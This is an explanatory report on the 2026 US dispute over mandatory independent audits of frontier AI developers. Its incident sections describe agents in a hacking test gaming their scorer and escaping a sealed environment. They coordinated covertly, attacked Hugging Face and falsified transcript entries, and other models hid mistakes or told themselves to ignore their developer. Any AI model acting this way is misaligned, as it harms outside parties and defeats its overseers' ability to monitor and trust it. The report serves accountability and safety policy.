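# Independent audits of frontier AI and the US government's reluctance to require them: the 2026 debate

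## What an AI audit is and how the 2026 dispute began

In an independent audit of an AI company, an outside party checks whether the company's claims about safety are true and whether its practices meet a standard, working partly from information the company does not publish. Outside checks of this kind are routine for company accounts, food and household appliances, but mostly not for the most capable AI systems. In 2026, a group of researchers, the heads of several AI companies and some members of Congress called for more outside scrutiny of those systems in the United States. President Trump's administration accepted audits that companies arrange for themselves but declined to require any.

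*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues from more than two dozen organisations, describes in detail what an audit would involve. It divides the work into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a particular claim or property, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the characteristics of a model or the organisation behind it. In the industry, "evaluation" usually means only a test of what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions. An auditor does both verification and evaluation, and needs non-public information to do either properly, because published reports seldom give the exact conditions of a test and don't show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

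These are advocates describing an institution they want, which in 2026 was largely a proposal. By their own account, even the best outside assessments of AI at the time did not make the extensive use of non-public information that is routine for auditors in older industries.

### Which systems count as frontier AI

The proposal concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Everyone in the dispute uses the term, but they differ on which models and systems it covers.

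Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability. A model is at the frontier if its scores on a broad set of general benchmarks put it no more than a year behind the best, so the threshold rises as the field advances. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill for the House of Representatives, instead sets a fixed threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A company is a "frontier developer" under the bill only if it and its affiliates also took in more than $50 million in the previous year, and a "large" one if they took in more than $500 million.

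Trump's June executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark.

The three definitions would cover different models. An efficient model that needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations could rank near the top of the benchmarks and not be covered by the House draft. A model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could count as frontier under the other two definitions and still fall outside the order. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability as the measure because it is more closely tied to the risk. That seems right, but a company can estimate its operation count before training starts, while it can't know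 its benchmark scores until afterwards.

"Frontier developer" usually means a company that trains frontier models. Brundage and colleagues also include companies that substantially extend someone else's model, but exclude the many firms that only build products on top of existing models.

### One claim, four kinds of check

The word "audit" can mean any of four quite different activities. Suppose a developer states that its model cannot reach the internet during tests. The claim matters because a developer measuring a model's hacking skill wants it to attack dummy targets inside a sealed computer environment, not real ones outside.

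The developer's own staff can check first. They can put the model in the environment, tell it to get out, try the connections themselves and read the network logs. They know the system better than anyone and can repeat the test daily. But they work for a company that wants to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early. Outsiders usually learn the outcome from a "system card", the report a developer publishes with a new model. Details of how the company reached its results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

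In an outside evaluation of the model, by contrast, a third-party evaluator, often under contract with the developer, gets access for a limited time, sets the model tasks and records what it does. On the internet claim, the evaluator could test whether the model looks for ways out of a sealed environment and how good it is at finding them. But tests run on the evaluator's own computers would not reveal a leak in the developer's. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, NPR reports; a voluntary standard among evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more.

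An auditor of the company would try to verify the sentence. The auditor would ask which test environments the company has, and whether that list includes the ones contractors run. The auditor would also ask what the environments' networks connect to, who can change the settings, whether anyone changed them last month, and whether a model has ever got out and who heard about it. To answer these questions, the auditor needs configuration files, logs, incident records and interviews with staff, most of which outsiders normally don't see.

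Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a model can pass every test and still cause harm through the way the company runs it. This can happen even if the model is used only inside the company. Such use is called "internal deployment" and may begin before the public release. They also want audit findings to expire when conditions change, because a network that was closed on the day of the audit may be open a week later.

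The paper grades audits by depth on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and trusts much of the information the company supplies. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company is being deceptive about anything material. According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. An auditor who looked into the internet claim in 2026 would therefore have had a fair chance of catching a mistake but a much smaller chance of catching a lie.

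Under the June order, government testers would assess how good a model is at cyber operations. This would help indicate how much damage the model could do once online, but not whether a given company's test environment is closed. Government testing can be broader than this. Brundage and colleagues credit pre-release tests by American and British government units with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But testers have depended on developers' agreement for access. Earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover other frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

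### Who is involved

The frontier developers in the dispute are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models, including some that are not public. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is a nonprofit think tank that promotes audits and helps write standards for them. Its cofounder Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that he plans some pilot audits but does not want AVERI to become an auditing firm.

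CAISSI is the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the name used in most documents from the first half of 2026. Congress had never formally authorised it, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, and the House draft would do so.

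The White House can direct federal agencies through executive orders and make agreements with companies, but a nationwide legal requirement for audits would most likely need an act of Congress. Republicans held both houses throughout 2026.

### From January to November 2026

- 15 January: Brundage launched AVERI, and published the auditing paper with it, on the principle that AI companies should not grade their own homework, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.
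- 2 June: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining certain models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to other trusted partners.
- 4 June: Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft bill to gather comments before introducing it, as the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).
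- July: News broke that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments, and Meta later disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- 23 July: House members introduced the draft's audit and transparency rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
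- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called on the industry to slow its pace.
- 14 September: Trump replied that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs, his third rebuff to calls for safety regulation in as many days by the count of Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.
- 29 September: Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards.
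- November: Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027.

### What the dispute is about

The White House does not object to AI audits as such, although Trump's post of 14 September, read on its own, sounds like a refusal of all outside checks. Fifteen days after the post, he signed an accord formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Under its terms, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

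The two camps also differ less over licensing than one might expect. The June order contains a clause to prevent anyone from reading it as authority for compulsory government approval before a model's release. Brundage, the best-known campaigner for audits, also thinks that such approval "will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". A company required to undergo audits could still release a model without asking permission. Some in Congress are making a different argument, for much stricter measures. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

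The first unresolved issue is whether audits should be compulsory. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company that stopped hiring auditors would break a promise, but the accord would not make that illegal. The signatories did say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

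The administration also has not ruled out coercing AI companies. Trump boasted in his post, quoted more fully in The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, and the Congressional Research Service mentions that officials required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities. But the White House rejects a standing duty that binds every frontier developer before anything has gone wrong.

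The accord and the House draft also set different standards for the audit. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Obernolte and Trahan's House draft also has the auditor assess whether the developer's safety plans, governance and monitoring are adequate to the risk of catastrophe. For the developer that claims its model cannot reach the internet, an auditor working to the accord could confirm that the alarm on the test environment goes off when it should, while an auditor working to the draft would also have to assess whether an alarm is enough.

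As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves at regular meetings.

The last dispute is over whom the auditor answers to. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Under the House draft, the auditor would need a licence, and the Commerce Department unit would analyse the audit reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over the evaluators they let in, and that only a legal mandate would change this. His complaint is about model evaluations, but it also applies to any auditor a company can choose, brief and replace.

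The positions of industry and reformers partly overlap. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in September for government involvement and independent oversight, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, counted third-party auditing among the ideas that large developers and safety advocates already share, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. How much oversight the companies would accept in practice was still unclear in early December, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers had not decided which ideas to put into a final bill, or whether federal rules should override state laws on the same matter (preemption).

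## What the 2026 incidents showed about companies checking themselves

The case for mandatory audits depends partly on how well companies catch their own failures. The fullest evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI, whose models broke into another company's computers during OpenAI's tests in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment.

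ExploitGym's creators put the share of tasks with no solution at 30–40%, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. They found they could leave messages for one another in a software store that OpenAI ran for its test environments, and some of them got onto the internet. They then targeted Hugging Face. METR thinks they did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

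According to OpenAI's own technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part.

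Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring software flagged, and it cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and knew that an AI system had carried it out, but did not know whose system it was.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm about agents tampering with the company's own systems, but nobody at first connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its attacker, which was how OpenAI learned that the attacker was probably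 its own test. Willison (2026) picked this out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff and tools had picked up signs of trouble well before July. During training runs in May, agents began asking one another for missing files through the same software store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run. The responders found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

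The agents continued until their traffic caused the store to fail late on 4 July. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions, and OpenAI let its hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or understand what it meant, even though responders had identified it on 27 June.

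Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as showing that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others it had seen. The failure to act is stronger evidence against relying on companies to check themselves, because a company that misses signs can buy better monitoring. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring worked and competent people reviewed what it had found, but the test continued.

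This was harder to judge at the time than it looks in hindsight. Models routinely cheat in tests, and on 27 June the responders saw agents misbehaving inside a research network, not a break-in. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it has promised to centralise its incident handling. But the staff who decided that the run could continue worked for the company that wanted its results, and nobody outside OpenAI knew there was a decision to make.

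### What METR and Redwood Research could see

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models, and people disagree about how independent an evaluator is under such arrangements.

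The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the other agents. Some agents handed out assignments, and "recruiters" persuaded agents that were running out of budget to ruin their own chances on a task for the sake of an experiment.

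The agents also learned to falsify the record of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all small and obvious trials. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than human readers. Even so, false entries are a problem for auditors, who rely on logs as a fixed account of what happened.

METR had unusually good access. OpenAI gave its investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and let them question nine OpenAI researchers. But the investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had barred its own researchers from using too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and rely on what OpenAI provided.

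On its first two visits, the METR team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen more broadly, some of which overlapped with the first batch, and METR heavily revised its findings. If the review had ended after the two-day visit originally planned, the public would have got a less complete account based on the company's own selection.

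The fuller set was too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It made errors that the team didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out.

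Hugging Face had run into a related problem in July. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines. Filters initially hindered METR too, until OpenAI lifted them. Anyone investigating an incident on this scale seems to need a powerful model with few restrictions, and METR had to rely on the company it was investigating for access to one.

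METR's agreement with OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May training runs and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR was not to assess the questions an auditor of the company would start with: how well the safeguards had worked, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

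OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been lost. It admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from such inquiries, and that this had influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

The result is strong evidence about the agents but weak evidence about OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later inquiries to go further by trying to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

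### Incidents elsewhere, and the trouble with outside testing

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported their incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

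Several failures arose in tests that involved outsiders. Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models' security, was involved in the cases at Meta and Google. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

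These cases are evidence against treating third parties as a solution. Each outsider who tests a model's hacking skill adds another test environment that somebody has to seal. If the developer and the contractor each assume the other has sealed it, hiring the contractor has made things worse. An auditor who reads records and interviews staff doesn't add this danger unless the audit also includes live tests.

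### Who found what, and when

The table below covers only OpenAI's cases, so it can't show how OpenAI compares with its rivals. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and, for the cases disclosed on 16 September, from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uploads a file to a public site in order to cite it | Probably October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
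| Agents in training swap messages through the software store | From May 2026 | Around 26 May | 5 August | OpenAI staff |
| Agents take control of the store | 26 June to 4 July | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | By 26 August | OpenAI's monitoring tools and responders |
| Model in training hides its mistakes | By 9 July | 9 July | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
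| Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems | 19 July | 19 July | 5 August | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| Unreleased model writes itself instructions to ignore its developer | By 9 August | 9 August | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Agents hijack a dormant German wiki | Spring 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | Early September, by Reuters | Unclear |

The last column shows that OpenAI found most of its own failures listed here, but it doesn't show that self-checking catches most failures. Most of these cases are public only because OpenAI found them and chose to publish them, and the table omits any failure that nobody noticed. OpenAI also said that its September reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about.

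The timing reflects less well on OpenAI. The file upload apparently went unnoticed for about seven months, and OpenAI then took nearly four more to disclose it. In the only case where the agents did serious damage to another company, that company had to discover the incident itself.

No outside evaluator is known to have found any of the failures in the table before OpenAI did. Hugging Face, an outsider, did catch an intrusion that OpenAI had missed, but it was the victim and found the intruders in its own logs after they had broken in. METR arrived more than two weeks later, by invitation.

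That isn't a fair trial of auditing, because no auditor had standing access to OpenAI's incident records. An auditor with that access could have read about the May episode in June, or seen the decision of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. An auditor who came once a year would probably have missed all of it, because only about two months passed between the first note between agents and the break-in. If these events support outside checks, they support ongoing checks by someone who can take a problem to people above the on-call staff.

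Such an auditor might not need to predict how AI will develop. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts have said basic cyber controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were a combination of weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. To the extent that the experts are right, an auditor who checked ordinary things, such as which systems share a password and who may restart a suspended test, would have caught many of the problems.

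Outsiders made the clearest difference to what the public learned. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked the German wiki and that OpenAI officials knew but had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It had also acknowledged other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

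OpenAI's distinction has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the Hugging Face attack harmed another company's security, whereas the wiki episode looked to OpenAI like a research finding. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such episodes. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed one, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In any case, OpenAI alone decided which kind of incident this was, and the public learned of it because a journalist found out.

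### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published new rules for itself in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six incident reports. "Misalignment" here means a model doing something its developers or users did not intend. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

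Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it. OpenAI aims to report a case within six business days if it is ready to publish, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other companies, go on a slower track with no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish a notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the public should hear about a case can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

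These rules would have helped with some of the cases in the table. OpenAI discovered on 9 July that a model in training was hiding its mistakes, and took about ten weeks to say so; a 12-day limit would have made this public in July. The rules would have helped less in the worst case, the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it would have gone on the slow track, so incidents with victims outside the company have no deadline. The rules also don't fix what went wrong on 27 June, when staff had the facts and misjudged them. A similar misjudgement could keep a case out of the process altogether.

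Press accounts describe a process with no outside auditors. Employees flag cases, OpenAI's technical staff judge them, and management has the final say on appeals. Nobody from outside checks whether the published cases are a fair sample of the known ones, or whether a deadline has passed. OpenAI wants to work with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria for what to disclose, and it was developing ways to report incidents to the US government.

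OpenAI argued in its September post that decisions about AI need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves", but its framework lets them examine only what OpenAI has decided to release. Earlier that month OpenAI had asked Congress for a national law that would, among other things, require developers to give written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a law would make some of these reports compulsory for OpenAI and its competitors, but somebody would still have to check that they were complete.

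## The case for independent audits

Most of the arguments for outside audits predate the July break-in. Brundage and colleagues made four of them in January: a developer knows things that outsiders don't and has reasons to present them in a good light; publishing more information would not solve this; people who buy, insure or invest in AI need a judgement they can rely on; and government cannot do all the checking. Amodei added in September that rival companies can't slow down together unless each can check on the others. Some of these arguments support audits but not a law requiring them.

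### What the developer knows and what it gains

A developer sees records that outsiders don't, and it earns money by persuading people that its models are safe. Supporters of audits therefore argue that someone with access to the records and no stake in the release should check them.

The argument doesn't assume bad faith. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. An outside auditor could help counter this even at an honest company, and OpenAI's decision in June to let its hacking test continue looks more like groupthink than a cover-up. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice after regulators had deferred too much to Boeing's own certification. Aviation already had compulsory checks, so the example is evidence against delegating required checks to the company, as well as against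 having none.

Independent audits can also help when developers are trusted, because an auditor who works with several of them can notice a weakness they share and introduce one developer's good safeguard to another.

Dario Amodei, who runs a frontier AI company, wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness and to add regulation. The usual objection is that a company already has reason enough to be careful, because it will lose customers and get sued if it misleads people about safety. Amodei doesn't think this is enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

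### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage and colleagues support making companies publish more, which would be the easiest way to inform outsiders, but they think it isn't enough. Companies hold back some details because they would help attackers, such as how a model might assist with a biological weapon. Some dangerous systems never go on sale, so the public can't test them. A capable model may also deceive its testers or do badly on purpose. And much of the evidence is hard to understand without training. Someone therefore has to examine the material in private and publish a conclusion.

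That creates a security problem, because each person who sees a developer's secrets is someone else a thief could hack or a competitor could hire. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Only some members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. AI tools could summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

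The comparison with accounting somewhat understates the security risk. A company may be embarrassed if its accounts leak, but anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the safeguards. Auditors would rarely need to take the weights away, though, and working on site removes much of the danger, even if it is less convenient. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but according to thezvi they gave less, partly to protect intellectual property.

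### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, took a more limited position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It wrote that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it.

The Forum describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. They can also provide expertise the developer lacks, such as in biology. The developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look, and should give them only "the minimum information necessary".

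The disagreement is mainly about who sets the scope of an audit, since hardly anyone in the debate wants to replace internal safety teams. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen an inquiry when something looks wrong. An assessor with the minimum information can confirm the answer to the company's question, but will struggle to tell whether the company should have asked a different one.

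Some of the Forum's cautions are practical and hard to dismiss. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and a model may not give the same answer twice. Documents describe how a safeguard should work but don't show how it holds up under stress. Few organisations can do rigorous assessments. Yet the Forum also says repeated tests often expose subtle but important faults in the originals, such as errors in how the developer ran them. That is a good reason to have outside checks, and it weakens the case for leaving them to the developer's discretion.

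### What buyers, insurers and investors need

A hospital that wants to use a frontier model can't investigate the company that trained it, and neither can most insurers or shareholders. If they could all rely on one competent auditor's work, none would have to pay for a separate inquiry. Brundage and colleagues compare this with cloud computing, where standard assurance reports helped businesses trust other companies with their data.

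Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because they can't estimate the risk. Audits might help them price it, and they could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard along these lines. Two contributors to the January paper work there. An audit might also help a business show a court that it took reasonable care before anything went wrong.

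The argument implies that careful developers should want audits too. Without them, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less. When customers avoid uncertified products, as they do with some household appliances, manufacturers pay for certification even if no law requires it.

Relying on audits also carries a risk, because an audit can reassure people more than it should. Accountants speak of an "expectations gap" because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals even though auditors had examined their books. To address this problem, Brundage and colleagues propose the scale of assurance levels described earlier, which would show readers how much to trust each audit.

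That would help an insurer who reads the whole report more than a customer who sees only that the model passed. Still, the alternative in 2026 was mostly the developer's own assurance, which can mislead people in the same way. The objection that audits falsely reassure people is strongest against shallow audits with impressive names.

### What government can't do alone

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations, with government deciding who is qualified and punishing negligent or misleading work, as already happens in financial auditing. They think most governments would struggle to hire and keep enough specialists to do the audits themselves, and to adapt as fast as the technology changes.

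Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who contributed to the January paper, gave a bleak account of federal capacity that June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He said he knew nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. Senior officials had fired a new head of the Commerce Department's testing unit (then called CAISI) within days of hiring him. They had also reportedly told the rest of the staff to stop work for much of a crisis over advanced models. Ball added that the administration did not seem to know what a company must do to get a broad release approved.

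But most of what he describes results from officials' decisions, which other officials could reverse. Congress could pay for more experts. The shortage supports building up the government unit as much as it supports relying on private auditors, and some lawmakers favor the first option. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X.

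Brundage and colleagues also favor private auditors for a reason that would hold even if the government had more money for audits. The government already regulates AI companies and has national security powers over them. If it also did all the auditing, one institution would control most of the oversight, and its mistakes or political motives would affect every company at once. Private auditors have weaknesses too, but these may differ from the government's.

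### Amodei's essay and the problem of trust between rivals

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. Although he did not offer a measured forecast, he feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

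A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. If all the companies promise to slow down, each may still suspect the others of carrying on in secret, which gives it a reason to break its own promise. An agreement is therefore unlikely to last unless someone can inspect each company and report whether it is complying.

In the first step of Amodei's plan, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third,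 democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it is possible and can be verified.

Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for its competitors and called on governments to require them to do the same. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the access would be permanent. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says he would not wait for legislation because laws take time, and he thinks companies can set voluntary standards more successfully if evaluators are there to verify them.

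The endorsements came quickly but were partial. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators, which it began doing in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed every part of the proposal. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also supported the call, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Among employees of frontier developers, 1,224 signed an open letter about being able to pace AI development, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

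Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they did, the strongest models would run inside companies, hidden from customers, and outsiders would depend even more on whoever had access.

Lawyers have warned that the second step might be illegal. If large competitors agree to develop their products more slowly, a court could treat this as restricting output under American competition law, InfoCom reports. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for safety agreements, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, thinks companies don't need one.

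The argument also persuades only people who think companies should be able to slow down. Trump disagrees, mainly because he believes China would catch up. The other arguments for audits apply however fast the industry moves, so someone who agrees with him can still accept them.

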